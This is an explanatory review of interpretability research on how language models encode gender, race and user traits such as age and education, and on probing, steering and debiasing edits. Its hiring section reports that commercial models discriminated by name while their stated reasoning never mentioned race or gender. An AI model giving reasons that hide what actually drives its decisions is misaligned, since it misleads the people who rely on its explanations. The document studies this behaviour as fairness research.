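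The researchers then tested whether the projection explains biased behaviour. They took 270 short biographies for each of the 28 occupations, with names and pronouns removed, inserted each of the 470 names in turn, and asked the models for the person's occupation, for a total of about 3.6 million prompts per model. The more feminine the name, the more often Llama correctly identified dietitians (a correlation of 0.68) and the less often it correctly identified pastors (−0.55). For one biography, of a pastor who wrote devotional books for sports fans, Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis and "journalist" when it was Alejandra.

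If the gender direction were responsible for the bias, a name's projection onto it should predict the probability that the model gives to the correct occupation. The researchers computed this correlation for every occupation and compared it with the correlation between the name's femininity and the model's accuracy. Across occupations the two agreed moderately, at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, but they differed widely for some occupations. Llama's accuracy on nurses correlated strongly with the femininity of the name (0.66), yet the projection barely correlated with the probability of "nurse" (0.12). For accountants, the correlation was weak for accuracy (−0.10) and stronger for the projection (−0.42). An auditor who relied on the projection would have nearly missed the bias about nurses and overestimated the bias about accountants.

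These results are only correlations, but the mismatch for nurses is hard to explain if the first component contains all the gender information that affects the answer.

### Separating what a word states from what people assume

Researchers have also looked for separate components directly. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don’t Forget About Pronouns*, studied two versions of BERT and a small version of ELECTRA, older Google models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides. They used sentences like this one:

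"The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring."

They isolated stereotypical gender by showing the model the noun and hiding the pronoun, and factual gender by doing the reverse. In both cases they subtracted the model's activation at the same position when both words were hidden, which left only the effect of the revealed word.

They gave each noun a stereotype score based on how much it changed the model's choice of pronoun:

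score = log [P(he) / P(she), noun shown] − log [P(he) / P(she), noun hidden]

"Nurse" scored −1.84 on average across the three models, meaning it cut the odds of "he" against "she" to about a sixth. Factual gender was coded as −1 for "she", 0 for "they" and 1 for "he".

Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe first rotates the activation into a new set of coordinates. It then learns two sets of weights over these coordinates, one for the stereotype score and one for factual gender. Most weights end up at or near zero, so the remaining ones show which coordinates the probe needs for each task. For stereotypical gender, it needed between 18 and 80, depending on the model. Limisiewicz and Mareček then tried one filter that removed all the coordinates used for the stereotype score, and another that removed them except where they mattered more for factual gender.

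The contrast was clearest in ELECTRA. The table shows its results with only the last layer filtered. The first two rows give the average squared score, so zero means the words have no effect on the choice of pronoun. The last two rows come from a separate test, in which the model had to fill in a pronoun in a paragraph that usually made the person's gender clear.

| ELECTRA | Original | All stereotype coordinates removed | Mainly factual coordinates spared |
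|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of gender-neutral nouns | 0.367 | 0.124 | 0.186 |
| Effect of gendered nouns | 1.360 | 0.100 | 0.901 |
| Correct pronouns for men | 68.0% | 73.1% | 75.7% |
| Correct pronouns for women | 62.4% | 28.0% | 64.2% |

Removing all the gender coordinates mostly reduced pronoun accuracy for women. The model lost the evidence that a person was female and defaulted to "he", which raised its accuracy for men. Keeping the factual coordinates and removing the rest halved the effect of stereotyped nouns. It also made the pronouns slightly more accurate than before the removal, perhaps because stereotypes had misled the model.

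The two kinds of gender are therefore partly separable, though less cleanly in BERT than in ELECTRA. In the smaller BERT model, accuracy for women fell from 71.2% to 58.4% even when the factual coordinates were left in place. In the larger BERT model, filtering four layers cut the effect of neutral nouns by 90% and left overall pronoun accuracy at 80%, but it also cut the effect of words like "queen" and "policeman" by 79%.

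### The same problem in larger models

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) applied a similar idea to Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their method permanently changes the model's weights, so nothing extra has to run alongside the model.

They filled 11 prompt frames, such as "The X laughed because", with 219 stereotyped professions and with 13 pairs of factually gendered words, such as king–queen. In each layer, they then looked for perpendicular dimensions along which activations varied with stereotypical or factual gender. The edit removes the stereotypical dimensions, except those where the stereotypical signal is very weak compared with the factual one.

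In Llama 2 13B, the edit spared between 12 and 22 dimensions per layer and removed between 304 and 782. This erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypical gender in each of the 12 edited layers, but also 54–69% of the covariance with factual gender. Factual gender was strong in a few dimensions, while stereotypical gender was spread thinly over hundreds. The difference may partly reflect the prompts, because 219 professions can vary in more ways than 26 gendered words.

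A toy example shows why the factual signal shrinks. Suppose that stereotypical gender lies along (1, 0) and factual gender along (0.8, 0.6). Erasing the first direction leaves only (0, 0.6) of the second, so the gap between "king" and "queen" shrinks by 40%. Limisiewicz and colleagues proved that erasing one signal leaves the other intact if the two occupy perpendicular dimensions and are independent given the activation. They thought the independence condition was unlikely to hold in a real model.

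To measure the effect on behaviour, they used professions and gendered words that people had rated for both stereotypical gender (x_s) and factual gender (x_f), from −1 for female to 1 for male. They then fitted the equation

P(he) − P(she) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

A good correction would bring a_s to zero and leave a_f where it was.

| Model and edit | Stereotypical effect a_s | Factual effect a_f |
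|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, original | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Stereotypical dimensions removed | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| Same, with factual dimensions spared | 0.119 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Stereotypical dimensions removed | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Same, with factual dimensions spared | 0.140 | 0.209 |

Sparing factual dimensions preserved more factual gender but also more of the stereotype. In Llama 2 13B, the protected edit cut the stereotypical effect by about half and the factual effect by about a third. Half of the stereotypical effect remained even though 99% of the covariance was gone from the edited layers, so the signal must have reached the output some other way, for example through unedited layers.

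Losing factual gender does more damage in translation, because many languages mark gender on words that English leaves unmarked. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, and tested it on English sentences that make clear whether, say, a doctor is a man or a woman. In Czech, the original model was 2.1 points better at choosing the right form for men than for women. Removing stereotypical dimensions without protecting factual gender widened the gap to 17.7 points, while the strongest protection kept it to 7.2. The unprotected edit also reduced the model's reliance on stereotypes, so a test that measured only stereotypes would have missed the wider gap.

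### Shared circuits and shared neurons

Veloso and Schütze asked which parts of a model produce gendered answers. They built prompts in which the evidence for gender is either factual ("The sister is nice, isn't") or stereotypical ("The nurse is nice, isn't"). For each type of prompt, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour without the rest of the network.

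In Llama-3.1-8B, the factual and stereotypical circuits overlapped heavily. When the model had to name a person's gender, the two circuits shared 84% of their combined components and 42% of their combined connections. Each circuit also recovered most of the model's performance on the other's prompts. On factual pronoun prompts, the stereotypical circuit recovered 87%, compared with 88% for the factual circuit. On stereotypical prompts, the factual circuit recovered 75%, compared with 89% for the stereotypical circuit.

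Veloso and Schütze then studied individual neurons, the numbers each layer computes in an intermediate step before it updates the activation. They found the 50 that contributed most to stereotypical answers and set them to zero. The table shows the share of prompts for which Llama preferred each kind of answer. The neutral answer was "they" or "person".

| Preferred answer | Stereotypical prompts, before → after | Factual prompts, before → after |
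|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 78.8% → 52.5% | 100% → 89.6% |
| Opposite gender | 21.3% → 17.5% | 0% → 5.5% |
| Neutral | 0% → 30.0% | 0% → 5.0% |

The model also began to get the gender of words like "sister" wrong, and its average preference for the right gender over the wrong one fell sharply, so the left column alone makes the correction look more successful than it was. The drops on stereotypical and factual prompts were even closer in OLMo-7B, where the probability of the expected answer fell by 7.4 and 7.3 points respectively.

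One neuron in OLMo's last layer illustrates the overlap. It acts as a small male-female axis, with words such as "spokesman", "handsome" and "Brothers" at one end of its output and "she", "her" and "woman" at the other. It contributed to pronoun predictions from names, factual words and stereotyped words.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a model that completes one sentence about a sister and another about a nurse with "she" has to raise the probability of the same word in both. Veloso and Schütze also selected neurons only by their importance for stereotypes, without sparing those that mattered for factual gender. Their results are a good reason to distrust that procedure, but they don't rule out a more selective one. Together with the two filtering methods, these results suggest that factual and stereotypical gender have partly different sources inside a model but share much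 of the computation that leads to the output.

### Where "they" fits

The work described so far treats gender as a scale from female to male. Limisiewicz and Mareček built this assumption into their probe by coding "they" as zero. The PCA method could not find a neutral component even if one existed, because it uses only the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", which include no examples of neutral language.

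Suppose a model represents "he" as (1, 0), "she" as (−1, 0) and "they" as (0, 1). The first number is the position on the male-female axis. It is zero for "they", but also for "table" and for a person whose gender the model has not yet inferred. Setting this number to zero would make "he" and "she" equally likely, but making "they" more likely would require raising the second number.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) treated neutral language as a third category. The researchers generated 8,600 sentences for each of the three categories, each with a gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun, and also used a smaller set based on stereotyped adjectives. They then searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that responded more to one category than to the other two. They scored each neuron by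 combining the difference in its average activation, the difference in how often it was active, and the relative size of the change.

In the test, the model was asked to rewrite a sentence in a feminine, masculine or neutral form while the neurons for the other two categories were switched off. If the remaining neurons control the target form, its share of the words should stay the same or rise, and the shares of the other two should fall. For feminine and masculine targets, the target's share rose in all four combinations of model and dataset. For neutral targets, it rose only for Qwen on the larger dataset, by 0.22 percentage points, or about one extra neutral word in 450. In the other three combinations, it was unchanged or fell slightly.

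The human evaluation was more favourable. Two annotators found that the rewritten sentences matched the requested gender 99.0% and 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.4% and 86.9% without the intervention. But these figures combine all three categories, so they don't show that the neutral neurons work.

Some neurons respond more strongly to gender-neutral sentences, so neutral gender may be a separate component. You et al. did not test this against a single axis, and the neurons may be responding to something else, such as the plural verbs that "they" takes or words like "person", which are more common in neutral sentences.

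The neuron experiment by Veloso and Schütze offers some support for the opposite view, that neutral language is partly what remains when the gender signal is weak. When they switched off 50 gender neurons in Llama, without pushing the model towards "they", the probability of a neutral answer to stereotypical prompts rose from 3% to 29%. In OLMo it rose only from 10% to 13%.

A direct test would compare average activations for the same sentences with different pronouns:

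n = μ(they) − ½ [μ(he) + μ(she)]

If a single male-female axis were enough, n would be close to zero or lie along that axis. Researchers would need to subtract the effect of grammatical number by comparing singular "they" with plural "they". Any part of n still off the axis would then be a candidate for a neutral direction. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that a single axis can place neutral language between male and female but probably can't make a model produce it.

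### Which layers hold gender

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) measured how easily gender can be read from each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. These are encoders, which process a whole text at once and are common in search and classification. They used 396,347 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender.

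They used description-length probing, which measures how quickly a classifier learns as well as how accurate it gets. In this method, a sender transmits the gender labels for all the biographies, in blocks, to a receiver who already has the activations. Each label in the first block takes one bit. After every block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far. Each label in the next block then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. At p = 0.95, that is only 0.07 bits. Compression is the length of the message at one bit per label divided by its actual length, and it is high only if the classifier does well from few examples.

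In the last layer of BERT-large, compression was 23, so a thousand labels could be encoded in about 43 bits. All the models followed a similar pattern, in which compression fell through the early and middle layers, reached a low near the end, and then rose steeply to its maximum in the final layer. The models differed more in the first layer, where the signal was strong in BERT-large and barely present in BERT-base.

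Around the low point, gender was easier to read from an untrained network of the same design, with random weights, than from the trained model. The untrained network has learned nothing about gender, so its score can only come from traces of the input words that remain after its calculations. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar therefore count only compression well above this baseline as gender bias. That definition is still too broad, because the measure doesn't separate gender that a biography states from gender that a reader could guess from the occupation.

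The final-layer signal was also hard to remove. Retraining BERT-large on text with the gendered terms replaced lowered compression from 23.1 to 12.0, but applying the same treatment after ordinary training lowered it only to 20.3. Training the models to predict occupations lowered compression substantially without any debiasing.

You and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion. On their larger dataset, gender neurons were most common in the first one to three layers, with a small rise towards the end. But they studied models that generate text and counted neurons that respond to a category. Many of these neurons may only recognise words like "she" or "waitress". Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured how readable gender is in the activation as a whole. Many neurons can detect gendered words in the early layers even if gender is easiest to read at the end, where an encoder needs it to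 predict hidden pronouns.

How well a correction works therefore depends on which layers it edits. Limisiewicz and colleagues got their best results in Llama 2 13B by editing about a third of the layers, in the upper middle of the network, and leaving the last two layers unchanged.

### Grammatical gender is a different property

In languages such as German, every noun has a grammatical gender, and for most nouns it has nothing to do with men or women. "Der Tisch" (the table) is masculine, "die Person" (the person) is feminine even if the person is a man, and "das Mädchen" (the girl) is neuter. A probe that separates masculine from feminine German nouns may therefore have found a direction for grammatical gender rather than for the gender of a person.

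Some words for people express both properties, such as "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for a male and a female doctor. A model that translates "the doctor" into German has to choose one of them, and may rely on a stereotype. To test whether the link between professions and gendered forms is shared between languages, Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R with prompts in one language and measured the result in another.

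The measure was how much better the model translated references to people in stereotypical jobs than to people in non-stereotypical ones. Editing with German prompts reduced this difference in Czech from 26.3 to 15.1 points. In Russian, a language never used for editing, the difference fell from 10.2 points to 4.0 with German prompts and 3.9 with Czech ones, but only to 7.0 with English ones. So at least part of what connects a job to a masculine or feminine form must be common to these languages.

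The same edits widened the accuracy gap between men and women in Russian from 25.7 points to 31 or 32, so they made the model worse at factual gender across languages too. The prompts covered only words for people, so they don't show whether the model uses the same features to mark the word for "table" as masculine. To find out, researchers could compute one direction from nouns for objects and another from nouns for people, and test each on the other set of nouns.

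## Does a chatbot represent its user's age, gender and education as directions?

The experiments so far concerned people mentioned in a text. A chatbot also has a user, who rarely states their age or gender but often gives clues to both. If the model infers these traits and stores them as directions, a developer could show users what the model has inferred and let them change it.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a prototype that displays the user's estimated age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the chat. It runs on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta with 5,120 numbers in each activation. Several later studies build on this work or dispute it.

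### Role-played users

Chen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with the user's traits to train their probes, but found no suitable collection of real ones. They therefore had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself write 13,900 conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. A typical instruction specified a male user and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 guess the traits from the finished conversations. Its guesses matched the intended labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. The researchers also tried to include non-binary users, but dropped the category because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

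The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe on every layer. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished chatbot message, "I think the gender of this user is" or the same phrase for another trait, and used the activation of its last token. For the control probes, they used the activation at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer the user. On held-out conversations, the reading probes reached 94–98% accuracy at their best layers and the control probes 91–96%.

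Chen and colleagues then steered the model along the probes' directions in layers 20 to 29. For each trait, they prepared 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards a different group each time. GPT-4 then had to match the two answers to the groups, a task where guessing would succeed half the time.

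| Contrast | Success with reading direction | Success with control direction |
|---|---|---|
| Older adult or adolescent | 90% | 100% |
| Female or male | 80% | 93% |
| College education or some schooling | 87% | 100% |
| High or low socioeconomic status | 93% | 97% |

The control directions predicted the traits slightly less well but changed the answers more, even though the researchers pushed equally far along both sets of directions. This fits what Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steer better because they were trained on activations for many different requests rather than for one fixed sentence.

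Some of the changes affected the content of answers as well as their tone. When a user in Los Angeles asked how to get to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights, but the model steered towards low socioeconomic status claimed there were no direct flights. Steered towards little schooling, the model described DNA as "a special book". The prices of the cars and New York apartments it recommended rose as the researchers steered it more strongly towards high status, which one would expect if the direction controls the behaviour.

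### What the words alone give away

Probe accuracy generally rose with the depth of the layer. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text, but this is weak evidence. A reading probe uses the activation of the word "is", which starts out as the same vector in every conversation, and information from earlier words needs several layers to reach it. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the model only carried forward phrases like "my wife".

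Garg tested how well the text alone predicts the same traits, without using a language model. For each of the released conversations, Garg counted single words, pairs of adjacent words and strings of two to four characters, giving more weight to those that occur in few conversations. Garg then trained several kinds of classifier on these counts from 80% of the conversations, and a linear one did best for every trait. The table compares its accuracy on the remaining 20% with the published accuracy of the probes.

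| Trait | Chance | Text only | Text only, user's messages | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 91% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 95% |

A text-only classifier that counts words predicts the users' traits about as well as probes of the model do. For gender, the reading probe's lead of two percentage points is about ten of 480 test conversations, and its 94% accuracy lies within the 95% confidence interval of the text-only result (89–94%). The reading probes for the other three traits also score within the text-only classifier's confidence intervals, and all the control probes score below the text-only classifier. Since the role-played users' messages alone are enough to predict the traits this well, most of the clues must be in what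 they wrote.

Garg proposes a way to express how much a probe adds. The floor is the accuracy that a simple description of the input already allows, which here means the word and character counts. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe covers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

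Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender this gives

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

(Garg reports 0.27, presumably from unrounded figures.) If the baseline were chance instead, the same probe would cover 88% of the distance to perfect accuracy. For education, the score is −0.24, because the probe did slightly worse than the text baseline.

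For traits measured on a scale, such as age in years, the floor and ceiling are shares of variance rather than accuracies. If T is the trait and O the simple description, the floor is

1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

and the ceiling replaces O with the full input.

These scores are unstable when the headroom is small. A ceiling of 1 is correct only if the user's gender can be inferred from every conversation, yet GPT-4 agreed with the labels only 93% of the time. If the true ceiling were 0.96, the gender probe would cover half of the headroom instead of a quarter. Garg therefore relies on comparing the accuracies directly here.

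Headroom can shrink because simple features of the text already reveal the trait, which raises the floor. This happens when a model has followed an instruction to make the trait show. With real users, a more likely problem is that even the full text reveals little about the trait, which lowers the ceiling.

Training on one kind of text and testing on another can lower the text-only baseline that a probe has to beat. Garg did this for published probes that detect whether a statement is true. A text-only classifier trained on comparisons of numbers scored 49% on translations between Spanish and English, no better than chance, while the probes scored 97%. For user traits, Garg trained the text-only classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those generated by Llama-2-Chat. Its accuracy was 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status, which leaves more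 room for a probe to do better. But Chen and colleagues gave no probe scores for this split, so the probes can't be compared with the classifier where the comparison would be most informative.

Garg takes the lower scores as a sign that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style. But a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reached only 77% on gender, so a simpler explanation for that trait may be that Llama's role-played users revealed their gender less clearly.

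### What the text-only result leaves open

Garg says the result doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of its user. A model that inferred gender would have to infer it from the words, so the floor could be high whether or not the model represents gender.

Chen and colleagues also have some evidence that doesn't depend on a trained probe. They had the model complete the sentence "I think the gender of this user is", and its answer was correct in 86% of the conversations. Accuracy was 77% for socioeconomic status and 60% for age, but only 45% for education, where chance is 33%. Unlike the text-only classifier, which had learned from thousands of labelled conversations, the model had no training for this task, so it must be able to infer a user's gender, at least from heavy hints. When the user asked about gender directly, the model declined to guess in 88% of conversations.

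The steering results also hold, since Garg's method doesn't test whether a model uses what a probe finds. It is less clear what the steering directions represent. If role-played women talk about dresses and role-played men about beards, the direction that separates them may represent those topics rather than gender, and steering along it would produce the expected fashion advice in either case. The missing flights to Hawaii suggest something broader than vocabulary, although a direction for cheap travel might have the same effect.

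Chen and colleagues also tested the reading probe on 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known, giving the model five comments by each. The probe, still trained only on role-play, reached 85% accuracy averaged over men and women. People don't write Reddit comments to display their gender, so this is much better evidence than the original test. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier trained on the same role-play and tested on the same comments would make the evidence better still.

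The control probe reached only 70% on Reddit. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the unusual input, since their training conversations contained no requests like these. Another possible explanation is that the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" prompts the model to guess, so a reading probe may pick up a guess that the model would not otherwise make. The control probe is the better guide to what the model normally infers, because it is applied when the model is about to give an ordinary reply.

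The researchers also let 19 people use the dashboard. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), though the sample is too small to establish a difference. The dashboard showed two women as men with some schooling, one who wrote that she owned no dresses and another who asked for camping ideas. These mistakes look like stereotypes. Even when the display was wrong about the user, it sometimes matched the model's behaviour. For example, a man it classed as female kept getting suggestions for dresses.

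### Stated identity and stereotyped interests

Role-played conversations mix direct statements of a user's trait with mentions of things that people associate with it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticised Chen and colleagues' data for this reason and built 14,000 conversations that separate the two. The introduction to each conversation either states a trait ("I am a 16-year-old") or doesn't. In the next six rounds, the user asks about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, which are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical of some group, like miso soup for Asian users. The study covered age, gender, race and socioeconomic status in three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

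The probes were trained only on the introductions, with an extra "no information" class for those that didn't state the trait. A classifier trained on the words of these introductions would have learned nothing about miso soup. So if stereotyped interests change the probe's output, the model's activations must connect those interests with the stated trait.

Stereotypical interests changed how the probes classified the user, though the effect varied between models. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classed Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. In Llama the share rose from zero to 24.6%. The probes were not entirely reliable outside their training data. In Llama and Gemma they drifted towards "child" even in neutral conversations that gave no information about the user.

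When users asked directly about their own traits, the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group, but indirect questions revealed more. For example, after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

When Gemma's users stated one group but had interests stereotypically associated with another, the probe often picked the stereotyped group. For several combinations, including all those with non-binary or white users, it did so in 56–74% of conversations and picked the stated group in only 24–39%. Stereotypes had less effect in Llama, but for some combinations of genders the probe still picked the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

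Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering them towards the group that the user had stated. By the end of the conversation, the steered models gave that group a higher probability than any other in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. When the steering was too strong, the models answered with only the group's name.

For users who had not stated their demographic group, the researchers steered the models towards "no information", but this mostly failed. When answering indirect questions, the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. A probe can detect that an introduction doesn't state the user's race without finding anything that would stop the model from relying on assumptions.

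These results are the best evidence that the models represent more than the words, because a direction learned from statements also responds to interests. But the probes again relied on the "I think" sentence, which prompts the model to guess. The probes also can't distinguish "this user is Asian" from "this conversation is about Asian things". The festival story suggests that the model represents the user as Asian, since it had to infer the user's culture.

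### Real users reveal much less

Real users' traits can be predicted from their conversations with only limited accuracy. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of English conversations in which paid participants had reported their own traits: 8,011 from PRISM and 26,521 from the Community Alignment Dataset.

Kimi K2.6, a large open model, was first asked to guess the traits of PRISM users with its reasoning mode switched off. It identified gender correctly in 58.6% of conversations, compared with 49.8% for always choosing the most common group. Of the seven traits tested, it beat that baseline only on gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33.0%, compared with a baseline of 59.7%.

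Linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than these simple strategies for almost every trait. The researchers scored the probes by F1, averaged over groups. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a probe finds with the share of its picks that are right. The best scores were about 40 out of 100 with all groups included and about 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing would give about 50. The most predictable trait was English proficiency, which shows in almost every sentence a person writes.

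The gap from Chen and colleagues' 91–98% is only partly due to the data. The models differ, and the 2026 probes used the end of the conversation without adding a sentence that prompts a guess. The fairest comparison is with the control probe on Reddit, which reached 70%. Most participants in the larger collection also started from a ready-made opening message, which gave them fewer chances to reveal information about themselves.

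Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether this affects advice. They added 250 questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to each conversation and compared the answers. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, although recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. In the other areas, at most two answers in 50 differed between groups.

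Regression models showed that the topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor of the advice. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for a job. A direct comparison for Gemma gives a sense of scale:

| Average difference in recommended salary between two users | Same demographic group | Different groups |
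|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A change of topic adds $173–194 to the difference, and a change of demographic group adds $4–25.

The topics people choose can still reflect their demographics. Younger participants talked about job searches more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. But adding topic to the regressions typically reduced the small influence of demographic traits by only about 15%, so most of that influence had other sources. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

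### Writing style and sign-off names

Differences between users may also come from their writing style. *It's How You Ask* started from 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each one twice, once using features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and once avoiding them. To compare style with a more explicit cue, the researchers also told the model to sign the document with a common woman's or man's name.

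Requests in the style associated with women produced simpler and less formal documents. The gender of the name had no significant effect on any measure, whichever style the request used. If the model had inferred the user's gender and then adjusted its writing, the names should have had some effect too. The study's results therefore give little support to its suggestion that models may use style as a proxy for gender. The lack of a name effect may be specific to writing tasks, since names did affect behaviour in the earlier experiment with biographies, where the model had to judge the named person.

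The probe accuracies mentioned earlier, 0.717 for names and 0.988 for style, are a poor measure of what matters to the model, although they seem to fit the same pattern. The probes averaged over all the tokens in a request, and the rewriting changed many of them, whereas the name was a single item at the end. A program with a list of the 20 names would be right every time, so the 0.717 mostly reflects how much the averaging diluted the name. The output test also appears to have used GPT-4, while the probes ran on a small Llama model, so the results don't show how a single model treats names and style.

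Both probes peaked at layer 5, but two properties can be readable at the same layer and still lie along different directions. The researchers infer that style and name gender are largely perpendicular. When they steered the small model along the style direction, it hedged more, but its text was coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

### The trait or the words?

If a chatbot represented its user's gender itself, then stating that gender or suggesting it through a name, a hobby or a writing style should move the chatbot's activations along the same direction and change its answers in similar ways. The evidence supports this for stated gender and stereotyped interests, at least when the model is prompted to guess the user's gender, but not for names and writing style. In real conversations, the topic affects advice far more than anything the model seems to infer about the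 user.

The models can therefore represent a user's trait when the user states it or gives enough hints, but in ordinary conversations they mostly represent the words, topics and style associated with that trait. Neutralising a user-gender direction might stop a chatbot from suggesting dresses to someone who had mentioned sewing, but it would probably do little for a young user who gets lower salary advice because the conversation was about looking for a job.

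## Does editing the direction change what the model does?

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a trait, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have changed activations along the trait's direction and checked whether the model's decisions change too. In most of the experiments below, the edit reduced bias substantially. How well it worked depended heavily on how the researchers chose the direction and which point on it they moved the activations to.

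### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen about 110 real CVs from IT workers. They submitted each CV with different names and pronouns, suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and the model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the candidate should get an interview. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates, in percentage points, between matched versions of the same CVs. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the results are averages over the four.

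With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and bias stayed below 2 points in four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, all four open models became biased, and the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest average gap was about 12 points, and the gap reached 15 with some individual instructions.

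Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps in the commercial models stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, which suggests that those passages weren't the main cause.

The commercial models' stated reasoning gave no sign of the bias and never mentioned race or gender. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a CV from "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same CV from "Todd Baker". It listed the candidate's military background and the CV's format as concerns both times, but it concluded that experience outweighed them only for Williams.

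### The midpoint edit

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models. They computed the directions from a separate set of 116 short scenarios, written by a language model, about decisions such as hiring and credit. The edit has four steps, which they carried out at every layer. For race:

1. Average the activations over all tokens in the texts about each group, which gives r(white) and r(Black).
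2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation σ, which measures how much that number usually varies. Then scale the result to length 1 to get the direction u:

   d = (r(white) − r(Black)) / σ,  u = d / length of d

3. Project both averages onto u and take the midpoint:

   b = ½ [r(white) · u + r(Black) · u]

4. While the model runs, shift every activation v so that its projection equals the midpoint:

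   v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The division in step 2, which Karvonen and Marks call whitening, keeps a few highly variable numbers from dominating the direction. If the group averages differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the whitened difference is (1, 1). They found that whitening reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' general ability.

Suppose the two groups' averages project to 4 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. Setting every projection to the midpoint, 2.5, moves an activation at 3.8 down by 1.3 and one at 1.2 up by 1.3. Zero is two standard deviations below the lower group's average, so setting the projections to zero instead would give later layers activations unlike almost anything they processed in training.

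In early experiments, setting the projection to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this is because Gemma-3's activations are unusually large.

They edited race and gender together by subtracting both shifts from the same activation. This puts both projections exactly at their midpoints only if the two directions are perpendicular. If they aren't, each correction also slightly changes the other projection.

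### What the edit achieved and what it cost

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the prompt described a highly selective job at General Motors.

Karvonen and Marks also tested the edit on CVs that only hint at race. They removed the names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly white and of broadly similar standing (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this preference, even though its race direction came from other texts and other cues. A college can also suggest region or prestige, but editing a race direction would be unlikely to remove a preference based on those. The result therefore suggests that names and colleges affect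 the models partly through a shared representation of race.

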